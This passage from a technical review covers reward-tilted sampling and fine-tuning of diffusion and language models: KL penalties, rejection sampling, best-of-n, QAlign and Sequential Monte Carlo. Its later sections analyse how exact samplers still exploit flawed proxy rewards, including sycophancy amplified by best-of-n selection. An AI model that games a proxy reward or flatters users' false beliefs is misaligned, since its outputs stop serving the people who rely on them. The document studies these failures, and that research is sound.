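Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (*Noise Hypernetworks*, 2025) trained a small network that adds a correction f(z) to the noise z. The KL divergence between the new and old image distributions is at most the KL divergence between the new and old noise distributions, so limiting the noise KL also limits the image KL. Their exact formula for the noise KL includes a term for how much the correction squeezes or stretches the noise distribution. They drop this term, which leaves a penalty of half the average squared size of the correction, and they bound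 the error for corrections that vary slowly with z.

The approximation can move the optimum noticeably. In the earlier Gaussian example, with g(z) = z and a reward of −(x − 3)², the simplified objective is best when f(z) = 2 − 2z/3. The outputs then have the correct mean of 2, but a variance of 0.111 instead of 0.333. Without the missing term, the penalty does too little to stop the network from moving different noises closer together, so the outputs are less varied.

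Shin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models*, trained a more flexible model of the tilted noise that needs only the reward's value, not its gradient. They optimized an aesthetic score and, separately, how well an image compresses as a JPEG file. With a four-step generator, direct fine-tuning raised these rewards but sharply reduced variety and a separate measure of faithfulness to the prompt. Tilting the noise also raised the rewards, but reduced both by less. They suspect that direct fine-tuning destroys knowledge stored in the generator. However, their training also approximates the KL penalty, so the experiment compares two imperfect optimizers.

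*Manifold-Constrained Initial Noise Optimization for Efficient Generative Model Alignment* (2026) presents an alternative to training. It targets a tilted noise distribution using Langevin dynamics, which moves a sample through many small, partly random steps.

### Which objectives lead to the tilted distribution

Fine-tuning can also target the distribution of finished images without computing its KL divergence. Anil and colleagues start from rejection sampling, drawing images from the base model and accepting each with probability exp((r(x_0) − r_max)/α), where r_max is the highest possible reward. The accepted images follow the tilted distribution exactly, and ordinary training on them teaches the model that distribution. In the three-image example at α = 1, this would accept about 7.6% of images, and a lower temperature usually reduces this share. Keeping a fixed number of top-scoring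 images takes less compute, but Anil and colleagues show that it tilts the base model by a reshaped reward instead of the original.

Many diffusion methods penalize the squared difference between the new and old networks' predictions. With the right weights and a sampler that adds noise, this penalty equals the path KL. Passaro and colleagues point out that some of the newer, faster methods choose the weights heuristically and compare the networks on artificially noised images, so the link to a KL divergence is weaker. The penalty also stays finite for deterministic samplers, so it lets the model change where a true path KL would not allow any change.

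Passaro and colleagues keep this penalty and add another that directly compares the distributions of finished images. The new optimum is a tilted distribution for a modified reward, which depends on the optimum. Their method matched the best reward of KL-penalized baselines and produced up to 29% more variety, but its target distribution differs from that of a sampler that uses the original reward.

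Without a KL penalty, the highest-scoring outputs are optimal even if the base model would never make them. Uehara and colleagues compared fine-tuning with and without the penalty on short DNA sequences, for which they knew both the proxy reward and the true reward. Fine-tuning without the penalty gave a proxy reward of 1.00 and a true reward of 0.76. A standard reinforcement learning method with the penalty gave 0.99 and 0.84, and their own method, which also learns the starting distribution, gave 0.99 and 0.88. These last two methods also use different training algorithms, so the gap between them does not isolate the effect of learning the starting distribution.

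With perfect optimization and no limit on what the networks can represent, the main objectives compare as follows:

| What training does | Optimal distribution of images |
|---|---|
| Penalizes the KL between finished images | Tilted distribution |
| Trains on images accepted with probability exp((r − r_max)/α) | Tilted distribution |
| Penalizes the path KL and also optimizes the starting noise | Tilted distribution |
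| Penalizes the path KL with fixed starting noise and a memoryless schedule | Tilted distribution |
| Penalizes the noise KL for an unchanged deterministic generator | Tilted distribution |
| Penalizes the path KL with fixed starting noise and a schedule that is not memoryless | Generally a biased version of the tilted distribution |
| Penalizes the path KL with fixed starting noise and a deterministic sampler | Base model |
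| Penalizes only the squared size of the noise correction | Generally not the tilted distribution; too narrow in the Gaussian example |
| Maximizes the reward without a penalty | Only the highest-scoring images |

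## How is the tilted distribution sampled, and how exact are the samplers?

A sampler only needs to generate outputs from the base model and score them with the reward. With unlimited computation, this is enough to sample from the tilted distribution exactly. Practical samplers stop early or take shortcuts, which introduces optimizer error.

### Rejection sampling

The simplest exact method is rejection sampling, which Anil and colleagues used to produce training images. It draws an output x from the base model, accepts it with probability exp((r(x) − r_max)/α), and tries again after a rejection. The chance of drawing and accepting x is proportional to p(x) exp(r(x)/α), so the accepted output follows the tilted distribution. Shin, Jun and Pang (2026) point out in *Uniform Race* that the procedure never computes Z.

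The drawback is that the sampler can need many draws. On average it accepts a fraction Z/exp(r_max/α) of them, so each accepted sample takes exp(r_max/α)/Z draws. For the three images this is 20.1/1.517, or about 13 draws, at α = 1, and 403/6.24, or about 65, at α = 0.5. As α falls toward zero the number approaches 100, because the sampler then accepts almost nothing but the exploiting image, which the base model produces once in 100 draws. A real model might produce its highest-scoring text once in a trillion draws.

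A developer who knows only that rewards never exceed 5 can use 5 in place of r_max. The output is still exact, but at α = 1 the average number of draws rises from 13 to 98. A limit that is too low reduces the number of draws but makes the output inexact. If the developer assumes a maximum of 1 and accepts every draw that scores at least 1, the sampler needs only about two draws, but it produces the exploiting image 2.0% of the time instead of 13.2%.

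Diffusion models generate in steps, so a sampler can also reject single steps instead of whole images. It proposes the next partly denoised image from the base model and accepts it with a probability that rises with its soft value. This method is exact if the soft values are exact, but it needs an upper limit on them, and if that limit is too loose, the sampler rejects almost every proposal. Madhow, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment*, train a model to predict a suitable limit from the current partly denoised image. If that image is unlikely to lead to a high reward, the predicted limit is low, so the sampler needs fewer proposals before it accepts one. Occasionally a soft value exceeds the predicted limit, which causes a small error. A parameter δ controls how often this happens, and the paper bounds the error.

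Madhow and colleagues tested the method on a two-dimensional problem in which about one in 1,000 draws from the base model lands in the rewarded region. Stepwise rejection sampling took 69 times as much computation as ordinary generation, while the learned limits took 5.5 times as much and gave closely matching samples. Both methods' samples deviated somewhat from the tilted distribution because the soft values were estimates. In a second test, a diffusion language model had to write three sentences beginning with A, B and C. At the lowest temperature, rejection sampling gave an average reward of 0.923 with 12.6 times the ordinary computation, and the learned limits gave 0.917 with 1.6 times.

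### Picking one of n draws

Rejection sampling can run for a long time before it accepts anything. Many developers prefer a fixed budget: draw n outputs and return one of them. Best-of-n returns the one with the highest reward. Soft best-of-n, which *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) introduced, makes a random choice instead:

1. Draw n outputs from the base model.
2. Give each output the weight exp(r(x)/α).
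3. Pick one at random, with probability proportional to its weight.

At a very high temperature, all the weights are nearly equal and the sampler returns an ordinary base-model output, while a very low temperature makes it nearly always pick the sample with the highest reward, as in best-of-n. At any fixed temperature, the output distribution approaches the tilted distribution as n grows.

How fast it does so depends on the coverage coefficient C, the average of p*(x)/p(x) over outputs drawn from p*. The paper's bound on the KL divergence from the tilted distribution to the sampler's distribution is equivalent to ln(1 + (C − 1)/n). In the three-image example, C is 2.7 at α = 1 and 42 at α = 0.5, so the same guarantee takes 24 times as many draws at the lower temperature. For any reward between 0 and 1, a second bound in the paper guarantees a divergence of at most 0.01 with 28 draws at α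 = 1 and with about 550,000 draws at α = 0.1.

Shin, Jun and Pang found a better way to choose among the same draws, called uniform race. It divides each weight by a separate random number between 0 and 1 and returns the output with the largest result. They measure error by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outputs. If M is the largest value of p*(x)/p(x), the error of uniform race is at most (1 − 1/M)^n, and no other way of choosing among n draws has a better worst-case guarantee. Uniform race can be run without knowing M. For the three images at α = 1, M is 13.2, so 50 draws bring the error below 2%.

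The three methods produce the exploiting image at these rates, compared with 13.2% under the tilted distribution at α = 1:

| Method | n = 10 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Soft best-of-n | 6.1% | 11.9% |
| Uniform race | 7.2% | 13.2% |
| Best-of-n | 9.6% | 63.4% |

Best-of-n overshoots because it has no fixed target distribution. Increasing n makes it select more strongly for reward, whereas soft best-of-n and uniform race use the extra draws to better approximate the same distribution. *Sample, Don't Search* (Faria and Smith, 2025) derives a rough conversion from n to a temperature α, assuming approximately normal rewards. If the rewards have a standard deviation of 1, best-of-100 behaves like a tilted distribution with α ≈ 0.42, and best-of-10,000 like one with α ≈ 0.27.

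Best-of-Poisson, from Khalaf and colleagues, gets closer to a tilted distribution by making the number of draws random:

1. Draw a whole number k from a Poisson distribution with mean μ.
2. Draw k + 1 outputs from the base model.
3. Return the one with the highest reward.

If the base model's rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, the reward of the best of n draws has density n x^(n−1). When n − 1 is Poisson with mean μ, averaging over n gives the density (μx + 1) exp(μ(x − 1)), which is close to an exponential tilt. The exponential tilt with the same average reward has a KL divergence from the base model that is at most 0.007 lower.

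Real rewards are not evenly spread, so Khalaf and colleagues replace each reward with its percentile among the base model's outputs. Their method therefore approximates a tilt by percentile instead of by the original reward. Lowering the exploiting image's reward from 3 to 1.1 would not change how the method treats it, because the image would still rank first. Under the original tilt at α = 1, the same change would cut the image's probability from 13.2% to 2.2%.

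### The log N limit

No method that returns one of N base-model draws can move far from the base model. An output x appears among N draws with probability at most N × p(x), and the sampler cannot return it unless it appears. So if q is the sampler's output distribution, q(x) ≤ N p(x) for every x. It follows that ln(q(x)/p(x)) is never more than ln N, and neither is its average:

KL(q‖p) ≤ ln N

The limit on KL divergence is 4.6 for 100 draws and 6.9 for 1,000. Sampling from a tilted distribution with a KL divergence of 20 would take at least 485 million draws, whatever the selection rule.

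For best-of-n, *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves a slightly tighter upper bound on the divergence, ln n − (n − 1)/n, which researchers had often used as the exact value. For n = 100, the bound is 3.6, while the actual divergence on the three images is 2.9.

For soft best-of-n, the temperature matters too. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) gives a bound that is accurate at very high and very low temperatures and looser in between. Phan and colleagues tighten such bounds by considering how often the base model produces high-reward outputs as well as the range of the rewards.

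Selecting from N draws can also fail to reproduce a target whose divergence is well below ln N. The three-image tilt at α = 1 has a divergence of only 0.32 and gives the exploiting image a probability of 13.2%. Ten draws include that image only 9.6% of the time, so no selection rule can return it often enough. At least 15 draws are needed to reach 13.2%.

Selecting during generation is one way around the limit, because the sampler can still build on a good beginning. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* notes that selecting block by block generally reaches similar trade-offs between reward and KL with a tenth as many draws.

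### A Markov chain for text

Another option is to revise a finished answer repeatedly. QAlign, the method in Faria and Smith, is a Markov chain, meaning that each new answer depends only on the one before it. It begins with an ordinary answer y from the base model and repeats these steps:

1. Pick a position in y uniformly at random.
2. Keep the text before that position and let the base model write a new ending. Call the result y′.
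3. Move to y′ with probability min(1, exp((r(y′) − r(y))/α) × length of y/length of y′). Otherwise keep y.

At α = 1, a new answer of the same length with a reward one point lower has a 37% chance of acceptance. One with the same reward but twice the length has a 50% chance.

The acceptance rule comes from the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which compares how likely the two answers are under the target and how likely the chain is to propose each from the other. Z cancels because it appears in both target probabilities. The base model's probabilities cancel too, because the base model writes the new endings. Only the reward difference and the length ratio remain. The length ratio corrects for each position in a longer answer having a smaller chance of being the cut. Without it, the chain would sample each answer in proportion to its tilted probability times its length, and so oversample long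 answers.

QAlign needs no access to weights or token probabilities, so it could run on a closed model through an ordinary API. The distribution of its answers converges to the tilted distribution from any starting answer, but the theory does not give the number of steps a particular prompt needs. Each new answer keeps the previous one's text up to a cut, so successive answers carry less information than independent draws. The cut falls in the first tenth of an answer only about 10% of the time, so a bad opening is slow to change.

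The answer a user sees is generally selected from the chain's samples by a rule, not drawn at random. Faria and Smith take the most common final answer for questions with definite answers, and the text that overlaps most with the other samples for open-ended ones. Even if the chain has converged, this selection changes the output distribution, usually in favor of typical answers.

### Guidance and Sequential Monte Carlo for images

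For diffusion models, the ideal sampler tilts each denoising step by the change in soft value, which nobody can compute exactly. Approximate guidance uses r̂(x_t) instead, the reward of the clean image that the network predicts from the partly denoised image x_t. The sampler shifts the center of the next step in the direction that increases r̂ fastest, by an amount proportional to 1/α and to the step's noise variance.

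The predicted image is an average of all the images that x_t could become, so early in generation it is usually a blur with a misleading reward. Approximate guidance has no step that corrects the resulting errors, so running it more times only gives more samples from the same wrong distribution. In the two-dimensional test by Kim and colleagues, its samples had low rewards.

Their own sampler, Diffusion Alignment as Sampling (DAS), uses the same guidance but corrects for it with Sequential Monte Carlo. The partial images are called particles:

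1. Start K particles from random noise.
2. Predict each particle's clean image and score it, giving r̂.
3. Move each particle one denoising step, using the guided step as a proposal.
4. Give the particle a weight that corrects for the guidance and rewards improvement.
5. When the weights have become too uneven, resample: draw K particles with replacement, in proportion to their weights. Promising particles get copied and poor ones disappear.
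6. Repeat from step 2 until the images are finished.

If m is the probability of the guided step, the weight in step 4 is

[p(x_{t−1} | x_t)/m(x_{t−1} | x_t)] × exp((c_{t−1} r̂(x_{t−1}) − c_t r̂(x_t))/α)

The first factor lowers the weight of moves that the guidance made more likely than they are under the base model. The second raises the weight of particles whose predicted reward has improved. Suppose there are two particles and no guidance, with c = 1 throughout and α = 1. If one particle's predicted reward rises from 0.5 to 1.5 while the other's falls from 1.5 to 0.5, their weights are 2.72 and 0.37, and the first particle gets 88% of the copies on average.

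The tempering coefficient c_t rises from 0 at the start of sampling to 1 at the end, so the predicted reward has little effect early on, when the predictions are poor. Kim and colleagues prove that tempering never increases their upper bound on the variance of the sampler's estimates when the number of particles is large.

Multiplying the weights along a path shows why poor predictions do not spoil the final target. The intermediate r̂ terms cancel, just as the soft values do along the optimal model's path. At the end c is 1 and the predicted image is the finished image, which leaves

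[p(path)/m(path)] × exp(r(x_0)/α)

This is the exact correction that turns guided paths into tilted ones. Bad predictions waste particles, but the samples still converge to the tilted distribution as the number of particles grows. Resampling also favors promising starting noise, so the sampler avoids the initial value function bias of fine-tuning with fixed noise. The denoising process must include randomness, because copies of a particle would otherwise stay identical.

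Resampling also raises the ln N limit. Without guidance, the finished image has at most K^(m+1) possible lineages after m rounds of resampling with K particles, so by the earlier argument the limit is (m + 1) ln K. For four particles and ten rounds this is 15.2, compared with 1.4 for picking one of four finished images.

Weights and resampling can also correct other kinds of guidance. In *Composing and Steering Diffusion Models with Generalized Feynman-Kac Correctors*, Mattar and Freedman (2026) combine several diffusion models, for example to generate images that are likely under every model. Simply adding the models' denoising directions gives biased samples. Weighting and resampling the particles removes this bias as the number of particles grows, and the target distribution can include a reward tilt.

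### Exact, asymptotically exact and heuristic methods

A method is asymptotically exact if its error goes to zero as it uses more computation. A heuristic method may work well, but more computation does not make it converge to the tilted distribution.

| Method | Status | Condition or source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling | Exact | Needs a valid upper limit on the reward and no limit on draws |
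| Stepwise rejection sampling | Exact | Also needs exact soft values |
| Soft best-of-n and uniform race | Asymptotically exact | The number of draws must grow |
| QAlign's Markov chain | Asymptotically exact | The number of steps must grow |
| DAS | Asymptotically exact | The number of particles must grow |
| Learnable Chernoff Baselines | Approximate, with an error bound | Learned limits and estimated soft values |
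| Best-of-Poisson | Approximate | Close to a tilt by percentile |
| Best-of-n | Heuristic | More draws mean stronger optimization |
| Approximate guidance | Heuristic | Scores a predicted image and never corrects the error |

### What goes wrong with few particles

Kim and colleagues note that traditional SMC usually needs thousands of particles, which takes too much computation for a large image generator. With only a few particles, the sampler can miss a rare region. In the earlier example, only 2% of starting noises could lead to the exploiting image. A set of four particles includes none of those noises 92% of the time, so the sampler can produce that image at most 7.8% of the time, well short of 13.2%. Like the initial value function bias, this error can look like resistance to the flawed reward.

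Oh, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Parallel Tempering Initial Sampling in Inference-Time Reward Alignment*, analyze how many particles the sampler needs. That number can grow exponentially with the KL divergence between the noise distribution the sampler starts from and the one it should start from. If only a fraction ε of noises lead to a region with much higher reward, that divergence grows at least in proportion to ln(1/ε). They argue that tempering helps but can't close such a large gap in a limited number of steps.

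Repeated resampling can also replace all the other particles with copies of a few that have large weights, so that the finished images share one ancestor and look alike. *VASR* (2026) calls this lineage collapse. Its remedy includes systematic resampling, which keeps the number of copies of each particle close to the number expected from its weight. A particle with an expected 2.3 copies gets two or three, whereas independent draws might give it none or six. *VASR* also favors particles over tree search because particles run in parallel. Diffusion Tree Sampling took 4 to 66 times as long for the same number of network evaluations.

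Choosing better starting noise addresses the problem of rare regions. In *Ψ-Sampler*, Yoon, Min and colleagues (2025) do this with a Markov chain that targets noises whose predicted images score well. They argue that computation is best spent here, because guidance weakens as the noise level falls and can do little to correct a bad start later. Oh and colleagues found that such chains get stuck. In a layout task, for example, a chain may place two of four objects correctly and then reject every small change. Their method, PATHS, runs several chains at different temperatures. The hot chains move freely and find new arrangements, and occasional swaps pass these to the cold chain, which refines them. With the same number of reward evaluations, PATHS outperformed DAS and Ψ-Sampler at placing objects and at producing the right number of them.

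Other work improves the proposals. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) compares the ordinary base-model step with the optimal proposal. The ordinary step takes little compute but can require a very large number of particles, while the optimal proposal may need only one if the value estimates are accurate enough. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, try to learn such a proposal. They generate paths, reweight them toward the tilted distribution, and train a steering function on the result. They limit the KL divergence between successive rounds to keep training stable. The base model's weights stay fixed, but each new reward requires new training, which makes the method less convenient than sampling without training.

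Wang and colleagues report that their sampler scores higher than others on both text and images when all use the same amount of computation at generation time. Higher scores are only indirect evidence of accuracy, since best-of-n can also raise the score by overshooting the target. Small problems with a known answer provide more direct evidence. For example, Mattar and Freedman closely matched the exact distributions on Gaussian models. Nobody can yet compute how far a sampler's output is from the tilted distribution for a large image generator.

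## Does an exact sampler still exploit a flawed reward?

An exact sampler still exploits a flawed reward if the tilted distribution gives exploits a high probability, because it samples every output with its probability under that distribution. Whether this lowers the average true reward depends on the temperature and on how the proxy and true rewards vary together across the outputs the model produces.

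### The inheritance argument

The argument has four premises:

1. The tilted distribution depends only on the base model, the proxy reward and the temperature. The true reward does not appear in its formula.
2. An exact sampler draws its outputs from the tilted distribution.
3. The share of exploits and the average true reward depend only on the distribution of outputs, whatever procedure produced them.
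4. For some base models, proxies and temperatures, the tilted distribution has a lower average true reward than a milder tilt of the same base model.

In the cases that premise 4 describes, an exact sampler has the lower true reward too. That is reward hacking without any optimizer error.

Only the fourth premise needs evidence, because the first restates the formula, the second defines exact sampling, and the third is true of any average.

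The three-image generator illustrates the first premise. Suppose two people agree that the ordinary image has a true reward of 0 and the good one a true reward of 1, but disagree about the exploiting image. One person gives it −1 and the other, who likes noisy storefronts, gives it 1. An exact sampler's output doesn't depend on which person's true reward we use. At λ = 2 it produces the exploiting image 65% of the time, so the average true reward is −0.42 for the first person and 0.87 for the second.

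The argument by He and colleagues about misranked image pairs does not establish premise 4 on its own. The proxy ranks the exploiting image above the good one, so every tilt makes the exploiting image more likely relative to the good one. But a mild tilt also moves probability from ordinary images to good ones, so average quality can still rise.

Exact sampling is easy for multiple-choice questions, which are a rare case. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* uses science questions with at most five possible answers, so Z has at most five terms. It pairs a vision-language model with a synthetic proxy that rewards a wrong answer at a chosen error rate. If the proxy rewards one answer per question, an exact sampler at a temperature near zero gives that answer every time, so its accuracy equals the proxy's. A model that was right 70% of the time would drop to 60% with a proxy that is right 60% of the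 time, even if a milder tilt would have raised its accuracy.

### True reward in the three-image example

From here on, the exploiting image has a true reward of −1. The average true reward is then the share of good images minus the share of exploiting ones:

| λ | Good images | Exploiting images | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 19.0% | 1.0% | 0.22 | 0.180 |
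| 0.5 | 27.0% | 3.9% | 0.39 | 0.232 |
| 0.68 | 30.0% | 6.1% | 0.48 | 0.238 |
| 1 | 34.0% | 13.2% | 0.74 | 0.208 |
| 1.5 | 33.4% | 35.3% | 1.39 | −0.019 |
| 2 | 22.5% | 64.7% | 2.17 | −0.422 |

The true reward peaks at the hacking threshold, near λ = 0.68 (a temperature of about 1.47), and drops below the base model's level at about λ = 1.11. The proxy reward increases with each row of the table. Every row uses an exact tilted distribution, so reward misspecification alone causes the fall in true reward.

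For comparison, tilting by the true reward at λ = 1 would give an average true reward of 0.388. The good image would appear 39% of the time and the exploiting image 0.3% of the time.

At λ = 1, the proxy's tilt still has a higher average true reward than the base model (0.208 against 0.180), but its KL divergence from the base model is 0.321. If we compute J with the true reward instead of the proxy, J is −0.113 for the proxy's tilt, 0.180 for the base model and 0.278 for the true reward's tilt. By that measure, even perfect training on this proxy is worse than no training.

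### The slope of true reward is a covariance

Why does the true reward turn at λ = 0.68? Write t(x) for the true reward, and p_λ and E_λ for the tilted distribution at inverse temperature λ and averages under it:

p_λ(x) = p(x) exp(λr(x)) / Z(λ)

Differentiating Z(λ) multiplies each of its terms by r(x), so the derivative of ln Z(λ) is E_λ[r], the current average proxy reward. Therefore

d ln p_λ(x)/dλ = r(x) − E_λ[r]

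As λ increases, an output becomes more likely if its proxy reward is above the current average and less likely if it is below. In the example, the average proxy reward passes 1 at about λ = 1.23. Beyond that point even good images become rarer, because their proxy reward of 1 is below the average.

To get the slope of the average true reward, multiply this rate by p_λ(x)t(x) and add up over all outputs:

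d E_λ[t]/dλ = E_λ[t(x)(r(x) − E_λ[r])] = E_λ[t r] − E_λ[t] E_λ[r] = Cov_λ(t, r)

The slope is the covariance of true and proxy reward under the tilted distribution. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves this for any bounded measure of a language model's behavior. *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) derives the same identity for a tilted distribution of situations and a fixed decision rule.

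If the true reward equals the proxy, the covariance becomes a variance, which is never negative, so the average proxy reward cannot fall as λ increases. The KL divergence from the base model cannot fall either, since its slope is λ times that variance. The average true reward can fall, because its covariance with the proxy can be negative.

In the three-image example, the covariance is 0.120 at λ = 0. The ordinary image contributes 0.032 because it is below average on both rewards, and the good image contributes 0.122 because it is above average on both. The exploiting image is far above average on one reward and far below on the other, but it subtracts only 0.033 because it is so rare. At λ = 1, the first two images together contribute 0.152 and the exploiting image subtracts 0.362, so the covariance is −0.210. This change comes entirely from the images' frequencies, since their rewards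 are the same at both values of λ.

A developer who checked this proxy on the base model's outputs would find a correlation of 0.61 with the true reward, but under the tilt at λ = 1 the correlation is −0.32. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) describes the same breakdown in reinforcement learning, where optimization leads to situations that the base policy rarely reaches. In its traffic example, the policy that exploited the proxy relied on cars stopping indefinitely on highway on-ramps, which human drivers almost never do.

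The total change in true reward has a similar formula, also from Shapira and colleagues, which needs only the base model's outputs:

E_λ[t] − E_0[t] = Cov_0(t, exp(λr)) / Z(λ)

Tilting makes a behavior more common exactly when the average of exp(λr) is higher among base-model outputs that show the behavior than among those that don't. If the base model almost always or almost never shows the behavior, a moderate tilt changes its frequency very little.

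The direction of the effect can reverse as λ grows. Shapira and colleagues construct a case involving sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's false belief. Suppose every agreeing answer has a proxy reward of 1, while 99% of correcting answers have a reward of 0 and the other 1% have a reward of 3. Agreement then has the higher average reward, and at any positive λ below about 2.25 the tilted model agrees more often than the base model does. At higher λ it agrees less often, because the rare corrections with a reward of 3 dominate the exponential average. Extrapolating from a test at low λ would therefore give the wrong direction at high λ.

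Shapira and colleagues also tested the prediction on language models. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the questions. They then applied best-of-n to a different model. Drawing more candidates made the selected answers more sycophantic on the questions where agreement scored higher on average, and less sycophantic on the rest.

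Best-of-n differs from the exact tilt, although a similar covariance formula holds for it, with a power of the reward's percentile in place of the exponential. The reward gaps may also partly reflect style, because Shapira and colleagues used different instructions to produce the agreeing and correcting responses, and a reward model may score a more encouraging tone higher. Still, the reward scores they measured beforehand predicted whether selection would increase or decrease the behavior.

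### How optimizer error changes the true reward

An imperfect optimizer may have a higher or a lower true reward than the exact tilt. The table lists several generators for the three-image example, in order of J at α = 1 with the proxy as the reward:

| Generator | Exploiting images | J | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted distribution | 13.2% | 0.417 | 0.208 |
| Optimum with fixed starting noise | 1.9% | 0.333 | 0.366 |
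| Best generator that never exploits | 0% | 0.275 | 0.392 |
| Base model | 1.0% | 0.220 | 0.180 |
| Best of 11 draws | 10.5% | −0.104 | 0.705 |
| Always the good image | 0% | −0.661 | 1 |
| Always the exploiting image | 100% | −1.605 | −1 |

The second row is the biased optimum from the earlier example, in which only 2% of starting noises could lead to the exploiting image. The third is what a training run might reach if it never found the exploit. Both fail by the standard of J, but their true reward is much higher than that of the distribution they were supposed to reach. Replacing either with an exact sampler would make the images worse on average.

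The last two rows describe collapsed generators, which produce the same image every time. Both have a very low J, but the true reward is 1 if training settled on the good image and −1 if it settled on the exploit. An exact sampler would be much better than the second generator.

Best-of-n does well here because it selects by rank, so the size of the exploiting image's lead in reward has no effect. With 11 draws, the most common result is a batch with a good image and no exploiting one. That advantage disappears with more draws, and at n = 100 the true reward is −0.27.

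So optimizer error can raise or lower true reward, but a small enough error cannot change it much. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance between two distributions is at most the square root of half their KL divergence. If a generator q has KL(q‖p*) = 0.01, its total variation distance from the tilted distribution is at most 0.071. True rewards in the example span two points, so the generator's average true reward is within 0.142 of the exact sampler's. As an optimizer approaches its target distribution, its average true reward must approach the target's, whether that means rising or falling.

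### A theorem about turning points

In the three-image example, the true reward rises once and falls once. Khalaf and colleagues offer a general theorem that would allow at most one turning point. They first convert each proxy reward into its percentile, so that the base model's scores x are uniform between 0 and 1. Write t(x) for the average true reward of outputs with score x. A method with strength θ turns the uniform distribution of scores into a new density p_θ(x), and the theorem assumes that:

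- for any two scores, raising θ shifts the odds toward the higher one;
- the derivative of ln p_θ(x) with respect to θ is continuous in x and increases with it;
- t(x) is bounded and never negative.

Under these conditions, the average true reward either moves in only one direction or has exactly one turning point as θ increases. The tilted distribution, best-of-n and best-of-Poisson all satisfy the conditions on p_θ. The tilted distribution does so because the derivative of its log density with respect to λ is x − E_λ[x]. The third condition is mild because adding a large enough constant makes any bounded reward non-negative.

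Khalaf and colleagues call this the inevitability of reward hacking, but even their own statement of the theorem does not guarantee that true reward falls. Whether it falls depends on t(x). If t(x) decreases near the highest scores, increasing the tilt will eventually lower the true reward.

They also use the slope of t(x) near the lowest score to decide whether true reward rises at first. This does not work for a tilt that begins at the base model, because the initial slope of true reward is the covariance of the score and t(x) over the whole range of scores. If t(x) rises only between 0 and 0.01 and falls everywhere else, true reward declines from the start.

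The claim of a single turning point is also too strong. Suppose the true reward is 1 for scores between 0.9 and 0.99 and again between 0.9999 and 1, and 0 everywhere else. This satisfies all the conditions. The average true reward under the exact tilt is

[exp(0.99λ) − exp(0.9λ) + exp(λ) − exp(0.9999λ)] / [exp(λ) − 1]

which gives the following values:

| λ | Average true reward |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 |
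| 30 | 0.69 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 |
| 100,000 | 1.00 |

As λ increases, the true reward rises, falls and rises again. At λ = 30, much of the probability is in the first rewarded band. At λ = 1,000, most of it is between the two bands, and at λ = 100,000, almost all of it is in the second. A smooth reward that closely follows this one would give nearly the same values, so the sharp edges of the bands are not the cause.

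Khalaf and colleagues misapply a theorem by Karlin in one step of their proof. The theorem is about the average of a function of x under a suitable family of densities p_θ. As θ varies, the average changes sign no more often than the function does as x varies, provided the function doesn't depend on θ. They apply the theorem to t(x) times the derivative of ln p_θ(x), which does depend on θ.

The result holds for the tilted distribution under the extra condition that t(x) itself has at most one turning point. For any level c, Karlin's theorem can be applied to t(x) − c, which does not depend on λ, because the exponential tilt meets the stronger version of the theorem's conditions that this requires. If t(x) rises and then falls, t(x) − c changes sign at most twice, and if it does so twice, it goes from negative to positive to negative. By the theorem, the average true reward minus c can have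 no more sign changes than t(x) − c, and if it has as many, they come in the same order. This rules out a true reward that falls and later recovers, since it would be above some level, then below it, then above it again. The same reasoning covers a t(x) that falls and then rises.

The condition is plausible for a proxy that is informative over most of its range and fails only at the top, but less so for one with several flaws that take effect at different scores. If there are several turning points, methods that tune the temperature by looking for the one point where the slope is zero can stop at a minor peak or even at a minimum.

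### Experiments with a nearly exact tilt

Khalaf and colleagues start with an example simple enough to integrate numerically. Proxy scores are uniform between 0 and 1, and the true reward is proportional to x¹²(1 − x), scaled to a maximum of 1. The true reward peaks at a proxy score of 0.92 and falls to zero at 1. Under the exact tilt, the average true reward rises from 0.19 at λ = 0 to about 0.67 near λ = 13, then falls to 0.27 by λ = 100. Best-of-n behaves similarly, peaking at 0.68 with 12 or 13 draws and falling to 0.32 at 80.

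For language models, they use best-of-Poisson to approximate the exact tilt by percentile. The identity for J strengthens the earlier result that the KL divergences of best-of-Poisson and the tilt from the base model differ by at most 0.007. If a distribution has the same average reward as the tilt, the difference between their divergences from the base model is exactly that distribution's KL divergence from the tilt. The KL divergence of best-of-Poisson from the tilt is therefore at most 0.007. By Pinsker's inequality, the average of any true reward between 0 and 1 differs by less than 0.06 between the two.

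In their first experiment, they built the flaw into the proxy reward by hand. They generated 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post with a small language model and took an existing reward model's scores as the true reward. The proxy was identical except among the top scores, where they reversed the relationship so that better summaries got lower proxy scores. The reversed share ranged from 5% to 20%. They measured how often the selected summary beat a random one by at least 10% in true reward. For both best-of-n and best-of-Poisson, this frequency rose at first and then fell as the average number of draws increased, while the proxy reward kept going up. Even the smallest reversed share caused the decline. Because they put the flaw among the high-scoring summaries that selection favors, the result confirms the mechanism but provides little evidence of how common such flaws are.

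The second experiment used the small proxies trained on an established reward model's judgments, so their flaws came from training. A 1.4-billion-parameter model had written 12,600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and Khalaf and colleagues trained each proxy on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons. In half the runs, they corrupted 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators. They repeated each setting with four random seeds and tested the proxies on 800 prompts.

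Reward hacking appeared in some runs with clean labels and was more pronounced when the labels were noisy or the proxy had less training data. In other runs the true reward declined from the first extra draw, so it was best to use the base model unchanged. In a few runs with noisy labels, the true reward stayed flat or fell over small and medium numbers of draws, then rose suddenly at large ones. Khalaf and colleagues call this "reward grokking" and leave the cause to future work.

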